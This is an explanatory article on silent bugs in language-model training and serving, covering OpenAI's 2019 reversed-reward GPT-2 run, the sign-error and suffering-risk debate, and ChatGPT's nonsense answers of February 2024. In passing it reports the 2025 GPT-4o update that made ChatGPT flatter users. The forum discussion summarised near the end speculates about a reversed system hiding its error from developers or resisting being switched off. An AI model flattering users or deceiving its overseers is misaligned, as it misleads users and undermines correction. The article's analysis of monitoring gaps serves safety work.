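# Training and serving bugs that silently corrupted language model behaviour

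## How a coding error can change what a language model says without stopping it

A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that continues text. It depends on a lot of other software to train it, run it on specialised chips, prepare each request and process the reply. Many programming errors in that software cause a crash or an error message, and engineers fix them. A silent bug makes the model behave incorrectly without a crash or an error message, so the training run finishes or the service keeps answering.

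Researchers were collecting such errors before ChatGPT existed. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), the first empirical study of its kind, found 77 reproducible examples among 1,168 issues filed against TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced 929 bugs in five programs that run trained language models to 28 root causes. Both studies used public code. Outsiders studying the big commercial services depend on what the companies choose to publish. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is one of the more detailed accounts, and it notes that the company does not usually share this much about its infrastructure.

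### From prompt to text

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, then adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the reply.

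In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example that uses the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary reduced to four words. The first four columns of the table below contain their figures, and the last two show the result of applying the rules explained after the table.

| Next token | Score | Probability | At temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 |
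|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Software that always took the most probable token would print "all" every time. Text made this way tends to be generic and repetitive, so most services sample instead. They usually control the randomness of the sampling with a setting called temperature. The software divides every score by the temperature before the softmax, so a value below 1 widens the gaps between the scores, and a value close to 0 has the same effect as always taking the top token.

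*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) showed that a model's probabilities have an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very unlikely but together probable enough that sampling sometimes picks one. The model then has to continue from that odd token, and its text drifts further from anything a person would write. Top-k sampling cuts off the tail by keeping only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which the same paper introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps more tokens when more continuations are plausible. Both methods then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For Claude, Anthropic gives a typical p of 0.99 or 0.999, which removes only the far end of the tail.

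A programmer can get the arithmetic in any step of this loop wrong without stopping the loop. If the code sorts the candidate tokens incorrectly or drops the most probable one, the draw still returns a token, and the program accepts any token in the vocabulary as valid. The next pass then includes that token in its input.

### From text to weights

The scores come from the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the training code runs the model over existing text and looks up the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss for that token is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, the loss is 0.82 when the next word is "all" and 2.5 when it is "that". The code averages the loss over many tokens, works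 out which direction to move each weight to lower the average, and moves all the weights slightly. It then repeats the process with the next batch of text.

A second stage repeats the procedure on example instructions with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with no given next token to predict. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a scoring program gives each one a reward, and the update makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The reward can combine several terms, such as a prediction of what human raters would prefer and a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

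At every stage of training, the update rule lowers a loss or raises a reward that other code has computed. The rule has no information about what the programmer meant to compute, so an incorrect value steers training as efficiently as a correct one.

### Training code, serving code and the harness

This section divides the software into three layers because an error has different lasting effects in each. Training code prepares the data, computes loss and reward, and updates and saves the weights. Serving code loads the finished weights and runs the sampling loop for many users at once. The harness surrounds the model; it builds the prompt, keeps the conversation history and runs tools such as a search engine or a code editor. In a coding agent, the harness is a large product in its own right.

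An error in training code affects the weights the model learns. In *Plumbline*, Wen, Wang and colleagues at Amazon (2026) checked how three training frameworks handled five recently released models. For one of these, GLM-5.3-Flash, the code that marks which tokens count towards the loss left out the token that ends a reply, so a model trained with that code gets no training in when to stop. Correcting the code does not fix weights that are already saved, so developers have to train again or go back to an older copy.

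Serving errors do not change a model's weights. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, describe a fault in vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, that reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The same model gave sound answers in Hugging Face's slower reference software. The fault was in how vLLM limited the amount of earlier text that parts of the model use, and correcting vLLM fixed it.

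With the harness, too, a fix or a rollback restores the model's behaviour. When users of Anthropic's coding agent complained in early 2026, the company quickly established that the serving layer was sound and repaired the product around the model, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Harness faults can be tiny. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, Tibo (2025) reports that the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra newline characters around the description of the available tools. The team concluded that this change did no harm.

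A serving bug can also affect the model's weights during reinforcement learning, because the model has to produce text during training and developers commonly use serving software for that. A rollback repairs the service, but any faulty program that a coding agent wrote while the bug was active stays in the user's files.

Counts of silent bugs are small, but they suggest that most of the bugs lie outside the model itself. *torchtest2* (2026), which describes a tool for checking models before training, reports that such a tool could not catch six of nine silent bugs in one public collection, including a running loss that the code never reset and a shuffle that separated inputs from their labels. In a second collection, it could not catch 15 of 18. These bugs were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the distributed-training code or the underlying framework. Gu and colleagues studied bugs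 in serving by reviewing 70 resolved reports of silent errors in vLLM and a similar program, SGLang. The causes were spread fairly evenly, so an engineer who sees bad output has little reason to check one before another. The general machinery of the serving engine accounted for 30.6%, the definition or configuration of the particular model for 25.5%, kernels (the small programs that do the numerical work on a chip) for 24.5% and rounding for 19.4%.

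### Why ordinary alarms miss these faults

*LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that in conventional software, an exception leaves a message, a timeout exposes a program that hangs, and special tools detect memory errors. There is no such general signal for wrong results. Someone has to specify the correct result separately for each use, and that is hard to do for a language model's output.

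An engineer who sees a language model give two different answers to the same prompt cannot conclude that anything is broken, because a working model's outputs are random. A working model would therefore fail a standard software test, which checks that a fixed input produces a fixed output. Outputs can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove the randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 identical requests about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent to an open model at temperature 0, produced 80 different completions. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The differences came from harmless variation in how the chips round numbers, which depends on how many other requests they are handling at the same moment.

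Averaging over many requests reduces the effect of randomness but hides rare faults. In Codex, a bug in the code that restricts sampling to tokens of a required format made the model switch languages mid-sentence. According to Tibo, it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Neither the company's main product metrics nor its employees' own use immediately showed a problem, and the investigation began because users complained publicly.

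There is also no single correct answer to compare a reply with, because a request can have many good replies, and a damaged reply can look ordinary. The Gemma 3 fault is an example. When asked to total a food order with a delivery fee and a tip, the model gave $29 in the reference software. In vLLM, which had the fault, it set out the same neat steps but added $15 three times instead of the item prices of $15, $3 and $2, and arrived at $100. A reader would assume the model was bad at arithmetic, and the developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

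Bugs in training code can be hard to notice because a model trained by faulty code still improves. Wen and colleagues found an example with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The code that loaded its weights swapped rows and columns in one set of matrices. The matrices were square, so their shape stayed the same and shape checks could not detect the error. Training started at a loss of 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48. A loss of 1.48 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 23%, while 17.08 means about one in 26 million. That is far worse than guessing at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 12.2. The loss still fell during training, because each update improves on the current weights, even if they are wrong. The run passed the checks on whole training runs, which tested whether training was stable but not whether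 the loss was too high. Wen and colleagues counted 61 problems, 32 of them silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that passed these checks.

### Silent to the checks

The figure of 17.08 was in the run's records, and anyone who knew to expect 1.48 would have seen the fault at the first step. A bug is therefore silent when the checks in place don't catch it, even if its symptoms are obvious. The usual wording can be misleading. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* defines silent bugs as those without immediate or obvious symptoms, which would exclude some of the best-known cases. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a training run that taught a model to write only sexually explicit text. Anyone who looked at the output would have noticed, but the run finished while the researchers were asleep. A reply that switches to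 Korean halfway through an English sentence is also easy to notice.

Gu and colleagues' criterion, that the software keeps processing requests and returning responses without an error, fits these cases better and extends easily to training. A bug is silent if the system's own checks don't flag it while it is causing harm, even if the result is obvious to a person who reads it. The same bug can therefore be silent at one company but detected at another that runs one more test.

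### Bugs and badly chosen objectives

A bug is a gap between what code does and what its programmers meant it to do, but a model can also behave badly when the code does exactly what they meant. The GPT-4o update of April 2025, for example, made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to a combination of changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, that together weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI's 2019 project also contained an example, separate from its bug. The code worked correctly, but human raters preferred summaries that copied whole sentences from the source, so the model learned to copy.

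A bug and a badly chosen objective can be hard to tell apart from the outside, since in both cases the software runs normally and the evaluations may look fine. Engineers can find a bug, at least in principle, by comparing the code with the intended formula, a slower implementation known to be right, or last week's version. Such a comparison would not reveal a badly chosen objective, because the code correctly implements it, so somebody has to look at the behaviour and judge that it is not what they want. Real incidents can mix the two. Of the three changes that Anthropic blamed for the complaints about its coding agent in 2026, one contained a coding error and two were deliberate decisions that turned out badly. To users, they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

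## A reversed reward at OpenAI in 2019

In 2019, an OpenAI language model meant to write cheerful fiction learned to write only sexually explicit text because a change to the training code had reversed the sign of its reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes the error in one paragraph near the end but doesn't include the faulty code, so any account of the exact mechanism, including the one below, is a reconstruction.

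### Training GPT-2 on human choices

The method was an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a second model fitted to people's preferences. The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights on four tasks. In two, the model summarised either news articles or Reddit posts. In the other two, it continued a passage from a book, either in a positive tone or with vivid physical description. For the book tasks, the researchers first trained it further on BookCorpus, a collection of books. The paper's description of the bug suggests that it occurred in the positive-tone task, where the model read 32 to 64 tokens and wrote 24 more.

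No formula measures cheerfulness, so the researchers paid labellers, through the company Scale AI, to judge it. The labellers read an excerpt with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. The researchers then fitted a reward model to these choices. The model takes an excerpt and a continuation and returns a score, r. A softmax turns the scores of the four continuations into probabilities, and the fitting raises the probability of the one the labeller picked. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that ordinary GPT-2 continuations had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which means a score of −3 is three standard deviations below the GPT-2 average.

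The researchers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the language model, and used the reward model to score its continuations. Each run had 2 million episodes, in batches of 1,024, and each episode consisted of one excerpt and one continuation. When the code was correct, a model trained with only 5,000 human choices produced continuations that labellers preferred to plain GPT-2's for 88% of excerpts.

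### The KL penalty

A reward model fitted to a few thousand choices is reliable only for text similar to what the labellers saw. Outside that range, some meaningless strings get high scores, and PPO trains the model to produce them. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment, using an automatic classifier as the reward, with no safeguard against this. One continuation contains the words "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

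Their safeguard was to subtract a penalty when the model drifted from its starting point. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here x is the excerpt and y is the continuation. The starting model gives y the probability ρ(y|x), and the model in training gives it the probability π(y|x). The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty, and the logarithm is natural. If training has made a continuation ten times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is 2.3 and the reward for that continuation falls by 2.3β.

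The average of this logarithm over everything the model writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and ρ, which gives the KL penalty its name. It is measured in nats, and is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. For the positive-tone task, the researchers set a target of 10 nats. A controller in the code raised β by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowered β when the divergence was below it.

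A model's output can change a lot within a divergence of 10 nats from GPT-2. Suppose the model writes only one kind of text, but keeps GPT-2's proportions within that kind. Its divergence from GPT-2 is then log(1/p), where p is the share of GPT-2's output that is of this kind. At 10 nats, p is about 1 in 22,000. A model can therefore meet the target exactly while writing only a kind of text that GPT-2 produced about once in 22,000 attempts.

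### Three arrangements of the signs

The effect of a sign error depends on which signs it reverses. With the correct signs, the best possible model for a given β is

π ∝ ρ · exp(r/β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". To see why, call this distribution π\*, and let Z be the sum that makes its probabilities add up to 1. Then r = β log(Z π\*/ρ). Putting this into the formula for R and averaging over what the model writes gives

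average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π\*)

The first term does not depend on the model in training. The divergence in the second term is never negative, so the average is highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π\*. Training keeps GPT-2's prose but makes high-scoring continuations more likely.

If the sign of all of R is reversed, the average becomes β KL(π, π\*) − β log Z, and training pushes the model as far from π\* as it can go. In the extreme, the model puts all its probability on the single continuation for which ρ · exp(r/β) is smallest. A bad score makes this product smaller, but a low probability under ρ can shrink it much more. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so at least one string of 24 tokens has a log probability of −260 or less, while a score of −3 with β = 0.3 adds only −10 to the log of the product. The model therefore ends up producing improbable gibberish. The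 controller speeds up this drift because it responds by raising β, which now sets the reward for drifting.

The outcome is different if the error reverses r but leaves the penalty working. The reward is then −r − β log(π/ρ). The derivation for the correct signs applies again with −r in place of r, and the best possible model is

π ∝ ρ · exp(−r/β)

This model also writes fluent prose like GPT-2's, because ρ is still a factor, but it gives more probability to the continuations that score worst, as far as the penalty allows.

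An example with invented numbers shows how large the shift can be. Let β be 0.3, and let GPT-2's continuations be of three kinds.

| Continuation | Share under GPT-2 (ρ) | Score (r) | Share after training, correct signs | Share after training, r reversed, penalty intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 0.30 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.0005 |
| Neutral | 0.699 | 0 | 0.077 | 0.031 |
| Explicit | 0.001 | −3 | 0.000000005 | 0.969 |

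In the last column, explicit text gets a weight of 0.001 × exp(10), which is about 22.03. Neutral text keeps its weight of 0.699, and pleasant text falls to 0.30 × exp(−3.33), or 0.011. Dividing each weight by the total of 22.74 gives the shares. Explicit text rises from 0.1% of continuations to about 97%. The table omits gibberish because its share is negligible with or without this error.

Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug "flipped the sign of the reward" and "also flipped the sign of the KL penalty". This description fits the outcome if "the reward" means the full reward R. The first flip then reversed both terms of R, and the second restored the penalty's correct sign. This reading also explains their remark that flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text. If each term had been flipped only once, the result would have been −r + β log(π/ρ), which is −R and should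 have produced gibberish rather than the natural language they report.

The code's structure makes such a double error plausible. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), an account of rebuilding OpenAI's program, describes how the code first computes the KL term for each token and then adds the score at the last token. A wrong sign on the KL term and a second wrong sign on the total would give −(r + β log(π/ρ)), which is the fluent case.

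Writer (2024) interprets the bug in the same way in *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd*, the script of a popular animated video, but adds a story in which one researcher makes a typo one night before going home, perhaps by deleting a single minus sign. Ziegler and colleagues don't mention an individual, a typo or when in the day the change was made. They attribute the bug to a refactor, a reorganisation of code that should leave its behaviour unchanged. Writer acknowledges that OpenAI never published the exact details.

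Sign errors are easy to make, even when writing about this method. The paper's formula for fitting the reward model lacks a minus sign, and a program that minimised it as printed would train the reward model to favour the continuations that labellers rejected. Hugging Face's worked example of the penalty adds β times the log ratio to the score instead of subtracting it. Both errors seem to be only in the text, since OpenAI's models did learn what labellers liked and Hugging Face's program closely matched OpenAI's learning curves.

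### How the labelling instructions chose the outcome

The model was trained to write the opposite of cheerful fiction, and it produced sexually explicit text rather than stories of grief or despair because of a rule in the labellers' instructions. The labellers were told to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, and never to choose it, even if it expressed a positive attitude. The rule was sensible, since OpenAI did not want its model to produce such text, but it would probably have taught the reward model to score explicit text below merely sad text. Once the sign was wrong, explicit text earned the highest reward, so the model produced it however innocent the excerpt was.

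The rule was just as strict about other offensive content, and Ziegler and colleagues do not explain why the model settled on sex. The formula suggests a reason: if two kinds of text have equally low scores, the trained model writes more of the kind that GPT-2 was already more likely to write. A model trained on novels probably writes a sex scene more readily than a stream of abuse. In one of the paper's samples from before any reinforcement learning, GPT-2 continues an excerpt about what someone is wearing with "old-fashioned, sexy little dress".

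For some models, the labellers kept working during the run. The program sent them the model's latest continuations and refitted the reward model 19 times as their answers came in. Writer describes a feedback loop in which the labellers' growing disapproval trained the reward model to better recognise what they hated, and the reversed sign then rewarded the language model for producing it. The paper contains no such account. It implies that the faulty run collected labels in this way, by suggesting that a labeller could have stopped the run, but does not state it.

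If there was a loop, the labellers could feed only limited information into it, because they had to choose the best of four continuations. When all four were obscene, they could not follow the instruction never to choose such text, nor could they record that all four were terrible. They could have recorded this in an earlier version of the project, which asked for ratings from 1 to 10. The researchers dropped the ratings because labellers used the scale inconsistently and their scores drifted as the model changed.

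### Why the run reached its end

Engineers usually monitor a reinforcement learning run by plotting the reward. In the faulty run, the program was successfully maximising the wrong quantity. With the invented numbers above, the reward after the penalty would climb from −0.30 to 0.94, compared with 0.30 to 0.66 in a correct run, so the faulty run would look better. A plot of the reward model's own score, taken before the reversal, would have exposed the problem, because the score would fall from 0.30 to −2.91. Ziegler and colleagues do not report which of the two they plotted.

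The KL divergence from the starting model would not have revealed the bug either, because it measures how far a model has moved, not whether it has improved. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, from the course that accompanies an online textbook, practitioners watch this number during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. They could catch a run that was heading for gibberish this way. In the fluent case they would see nothing unusual, since the penalty still works and the controller still steers the divergence to its target. The divergence in the example is 6.6 nats, well under the 10 that the researchers allowed.

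The researchers were asleep, so nobody at OpenAI noticed the problem until the run had finished. According to OpenAI, a label usually came back about 30 minutes after the model wrote the sample, so if labellers were judging its output during the night, they must have seen the problem hours earlier.

In runs of that kind, the program would also have received the evidence. Some of the questions mixed two continuations from the model in training with two from the original GPT-2, to estimate how often the new model won. In the faulty run, the new model's share of wins should have dropped towards zero. The program could pause itself, but only when it had received too few labels, regardless of what they contained.

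### The Andon cord

As a remedy, Ziegler and colleagues proposed letting any labeller stop a problematic training run. They took the idea from Toyota's assembly lines, where a worker who sees a defect can pull a rope called the Andon cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line.

The proposal suits this bug well because the labellers were already reading the model's output and needed no knowledge of reinforcement learning to recognise the failure. A person who expects cheerful stories and gets hours of pornography can tell that something has gone wrong, even if nobody predicted it. An automatic alarm works only if a programmer has already thought of the right quantity to measure.

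The cord does depend on somebody reading the current model's output. For future work, the same paper recommends collecting a batch of labels, fitting the reward model, freezing it and training the language model to the end before asking for more labels. The reasons were that the live system was hard to debug and that falls in label quality often went unnoticed until training was over. But with this method, no labeller sees what the model writes during a run, so someone else would have to pull the cord.

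Scale used questions with known answers to filter out freelancers who performed poorly, and a freelancer who fears losing the work may keep answering rather than pull the cord. The cord also doesn't help with an error that leaves the output looking normal, as could happen when reward code mistakenly read Claude's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

### Sign errors and worst-case outcomes

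Some writers on the long-term risks of AI had already worried about a reversed sign in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system at least as capable as people at most tasks. They were concerned that it could lead to outcomes worse than human extinction. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses the term "suffering risks" for outcomes that would bring about severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

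Yudkowsky (2017), in *Hyperexistential separation*, argues that builders should keep any AGI design far from designs that could lead to a fate worse than death. If they wrote down human values exactly, as a function V, and built a system to maximise it, a single minus sign would make the system minimise V instead. The closer V is to what people care about, the worse its minimum is for them.

The same essay, Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, considers a decoy as protection. The builders add a second term, W, to the system's original goal, V. Under W, the worst possible event is that a piece of paper exists with a particular meaningless number on it. If an error reverses the sign of V + W, the system fills the universe with such paper, which is no worse than other ways of destroying everything. The essay rejects the simple version of this idea because a capable system would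 realise that W is the only reason anyone might produce the paper, and would remove W from its successors' goals.

If the reconstruction above is right, the OpenAI bug shows another weakness of the decoy, which works only when the error reverses the whole sum. At OpenAI, one term ended up reversed and the other did not, so the output was fluent and offensive rather than harmless nonsense. The decoy would not protect against an error that reversed V and left W alone.

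The Arbital essay favours a system that never holds a full description of human values, especially the part describing what people would find worse than death. If human labellers give every terrible outcome the same "bad" label, a reversed system has less information about which is worst. OpenAI's labelling rule instead marked one kind of text as especially bad, though on a very small scale. One reader objected in a comment on the essay that values are comparisons, so it is hard to see how a system could learn what people want without learning what they want to avoid.

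Brian Tomasik, on his website Reducing Suffering, describes a reversed sign as a near miss, his term for an attempt to give an AGI human values that almost succeeds and turns out worse than no attempt. He worries more about human sign errors than about hardware faults, which error-correcting memory can handle, and remembers getting college physics problems right except for a minus sign. His real-life example is from the 2016 US presidential election, when an aide to John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, asked the campaign's IT staff about a suspicious email. A staff member replied that it was "a legitimate email", and attackers got into Podesta's account. He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either that reply or an unintelligible one would have prevented the break-in.

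Tomasik also explains why even a small chance of a reversal might matter. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, a reversed goal could add about a million times as much suffering as a working one could prevent. By this rough calculation, giving a system the goal of reducing suffering does more harm than good if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and the reversed-sign scenario a toy example, and he is undecided about whether the conclusion holds. He also expects sanity checks and independent development teams to reduce the risk.

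A user of the forum LessWrong brought the OpenAI case into this debate in 2020. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* quotes OpenAI's description and asks whether people can still consider such a catastrophe extremely improbable. Most replies were sceptical. One commenter argued that everything else about the system would have to be nearly perfect for a single wrong sign to produce the worst outcome, and that GPT-2's output had been nowhere near the worst possible. Another said people would notice and switch the system off long before it could stop them. This commenter put the chance that a system trained from scratch on the reverse of the intended goal would kill everyone before anyone noticed a problem at less than one in a million, and thought it would most likely learn nothing.

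Others in the discussion were only partly reassured. One lowered an estimate of about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 and still found it far too high for something so bad. Another argued that one in a million was not an arbitrary small number, because the error had already happened once at a major AI company and extra care in future might reduce the chance only tenfold. The asker wondered whether a reversed system might hide the error from its developers. Someone replied that a system needs time to learn how to deceive, and this error becomes obvious early in training.

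An obvious failure can still go unnoticed during training. Nobody could have mistaken GPT-2's output for cheerful fiction, but according to Ziegler and colleagues, the run finished before they noticed the problem. This contradicts the reply on LessWrong, which states that OpenAI turned the system off. The delay did little harm, and a reader of *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* put the total at some annoyed content moderators. Such a delay would be riskier in a system that keeps learning after its release, because a sign error in an update could affect users before anyone reviewed the results.

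The one-in-a-million estimate also assumed that the system knows nothing when the faulty training begins. Its author accepted that this kind of bug was possible in a system that already knew a great deal and was given its goal afterwards, but doubted that AI would develop that way. GPT-2 was a modest version of such a system. It had learned to write from millions of web pages before training with the reversed reward began, so the faulty run only had to change what it wrote about.

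## ChatGPT's nonsense answers of February 2024

On 20 February 2024, a fault in OpenAI's serving code made ChatGPT give some users nonsense answers. The problem was as obvious from the output as it had been in the 2019 training run, but this time many people were reading the output, and they complained the same day. OpenAI fixed the fault by the next day and explained it in four short paragraphs.

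### The night of 20 February

OpenAI's status page for the incident, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), has a first notice from 6:40 pm Eastern time on the Tuesday, stating that the company was investigating "reports of unexpected responses". Seven minutes later OpenAI said it had identified the issue and was fixing it, and by 7:59 pm it was monitoring the situation. According to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night*, OpenAI declared the incident resolved at 11:14 am on Wednesday, about sixteen and a half hours after the first notice. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024) also gives a duration of more than 16 hours. The status page now shows a resolution time equivalent to 2:14 am, which conflicts with both reports. Gizmodo's reporter had no trouble with ChatGPT on Wednesday morning, although other users were still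 complaining early that day.

OpenAI dates the faulty change to 20 February but doesn't give the hour. If that date is in California time, the fault was live for less than 16 hours before the company acknowledged it in its first notice, at 3:40 pm that day.

Many of the bad answers began well. *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (Popular Science, 2024) describes one that recommended a jazz album and then repeated "Happy listening" more than a dozen times. Others were odd throughout. *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) quotes an answer to "What is a computer?" that included "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few". Some answers mixed Spanish with English or contained invented words. A post on X showed the fault in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses. Digital Trends thought the problem was related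 to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and noted that some people could use ChatGPT normally.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI said that "an optimization to the user experience" introduced the bug, but did not say what the change was meant to improve. Speed is a reasonable guess, because the fault turned up in kernels, which engineers often rewrite to make a model answer faster.

A model's vocabulary is a numbered list of tokens. The serving software handles each token by its number, which it then converts to text. OpenAI wrote that the bug was in the step that chooses these numbers, and that the model chose "slightly wrong" ones.

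"Slightly wrong" is hard to take literally as a description of token numbers. Neighbouring tokens in the list usually have unrelated meanings, so a number that is off by one can be as wrong as one that is off by a thousand. The phrase would make more sense as a description of the scores or probabilities behind the choice. Gizmodo paraphrased the statement this way, writing that the bug was in the step where the model chooses probabilities. OpenAI's wording allows either reading.

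OpenAI traced the nonsense to inference kernels that produced incorrect results "in certain GPU configurations". "Configurations" could refer to the type of chip, the number of chips that share one copy of the model, or the way they divide the work. A very large model does not fit on one GPU, so each GPU holds part of the weights and the software combines their partial results. Code that does this correctly in one configuration can fail in another. If only some of OpenAI's servers used an affected configuration, that would explain why, as the press reported, some users got nonsense while others got sound answers.

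OpenAI did not disclose the faulty operation, the model, the configurations, the share of users affected or the tests that the optimisation had passed before release. No later account by OpenAI staff seems to have provided these details. OpenAI's *Elevated errors on ChatGPT* (2024) gives more detail about an ordinary outage four months later, listing three separate problems behind it, including a bug that sent users empty replies.

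### How one wrong token spreads

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, so for a prompt c and a reply of n tokens, the probability of the whole reply is

P(x₁, …, xₙ | c) = P(x₁ | c) × P(x₂ | c, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | c, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If the software returns a wrong fifth token, the probability of every later token depends on it. The ordinary sampling loop never deletes a token, and nothing in the input marks this one as a mistake, so the model computes later probabilities as if the wrong token belonged in the text.

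A random fault would also produce answers that begin normally and then deteriorate. Suppose a faulty kernel replaces one token in 200 (an invented rate). The chance that the first n tokens are all correct is 0.995ⁿ, which is 90% for 20 tokens, 37% for 200 and 5% for 600. Most answers would therefore begin with a good sentence, but nearly all the long ones would contain an error somewhere.

A single token can redirect an answer. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) examined GPT-3.5, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time, and found individual tokens, some of them only spaces, where sampling an alternative led to dramatically different text. A different answer can still be coherent, though, and a model can often continue sensibly after an odd word.

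Experiments with deliberate faults suggest that one error usually does limited damage. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three open models while the models answered 13 sets of test questions. When a flip changed a token, the model took the wrong token as input and its later output drifted. The rest of a long answer was generally normal if the flip disturbed only one calculation and left the token unchanged. Averaged over the three models, a single flip lowered accuracy by about five percentage points at most.

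Persistent errors did more harm in longer answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models' average accuracy was 42.4% without faults. It fell to 40.2% when Huang and colleagues disturbed one calculation while the model was processing the prompt, and to 38.2% when they corrupted a stored weight, which affected every later calculation that used it. The ChatGPT fault was probably closer to the second case, because the software runs its kernels again for every token. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek sometimes switched from English to Chinese after a bit flip, so a numerical fault can produce mixed languages without any change to the language settings.

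The damage can also carry over from one answer to the next, because ChatGPT sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier turns contained mistakes, and that larger models were no less prone to this. Models that reason before answering largely avoided the effect, but ChatGPT had none in February 2024. Popular Science reproduces a reply in which ChatGPT apologised for its repeated errors and then asked about "a mind-ocean jello type". A user who asked for an explanation in the same conversation was sending the nonsense back to the model, and might have received more of it even from a server without the fault.

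### Temperature, precision and lookup

Before OpenAI explained the cause, a popular guess was that someone had set the temperature too high. Griffin reported this guess, but Popular Science could not confirm it. A high temperature does produce this kind of text. Suppose one sensible token has a score 15 points above each of 50,000 unsuitable ones. The chance of picking an unsuitable token is then 1.5% at temperature 1 and 96.5% at temperature 2.

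The temperature guess fits OpenAI's statement badly. OpenAI reported incorrect results on some GPUs, but a working kernel would apply even a badly chosen temperature correctly on any GPU. A high temperature also makes exact repetition less likely, so it doesn't easily explain an answer that repeats "Happy listening" over and over.

A commenter on *ChatGPT having a stroke?* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, passed on a related but better theory, that the code divided by the wrong quantity after the number of GPUs changed. If it divided by eight instead of four, for example, the scores would be half as large as they should be, which would have the same effect on sampling as doubling the temperature. This would be a real kernel error that occurred only in certain GPU configurations. However, the commenter offered no evidence for the theory, and it doesn't explain the repetition.

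Another reader of the same blog took OpenAI's write-up to mean that the computation had run with insufficient precision. The write-up does not mention precision, but the guess is plausible, since storing numbers with fewer digits is a common way to speed up a model, and GPUs differ in the number formats they support. However, rounding errors may be too small to explain the nonsense. In Thinking Machines' experiment, small rounding differences only changed "Queens, New York" to "New York City". In *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) corrupted single numbers that an open model had stored while reading its instructions. Moderate changes altered the wording of many replies and made some of them wrong, but left them coherent. Only enormous changes made replies incoherent, and even those did not always do so.

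These results don't rule out low precision, because a kernel that rounds every number badly could do more harm than one corrupted value. But they suggest that ordinary rounding was not enough and that the error would have had to be large, as it can be when a result exceeds the largest number a format can hold. A third reader suggested that the software had rounded very small probabilities down to zero. That would remove unlikely tokens, much as top-p sampling does on purpose, and would tend to make the text blander. It could explain the repetition but hardly the invented words.

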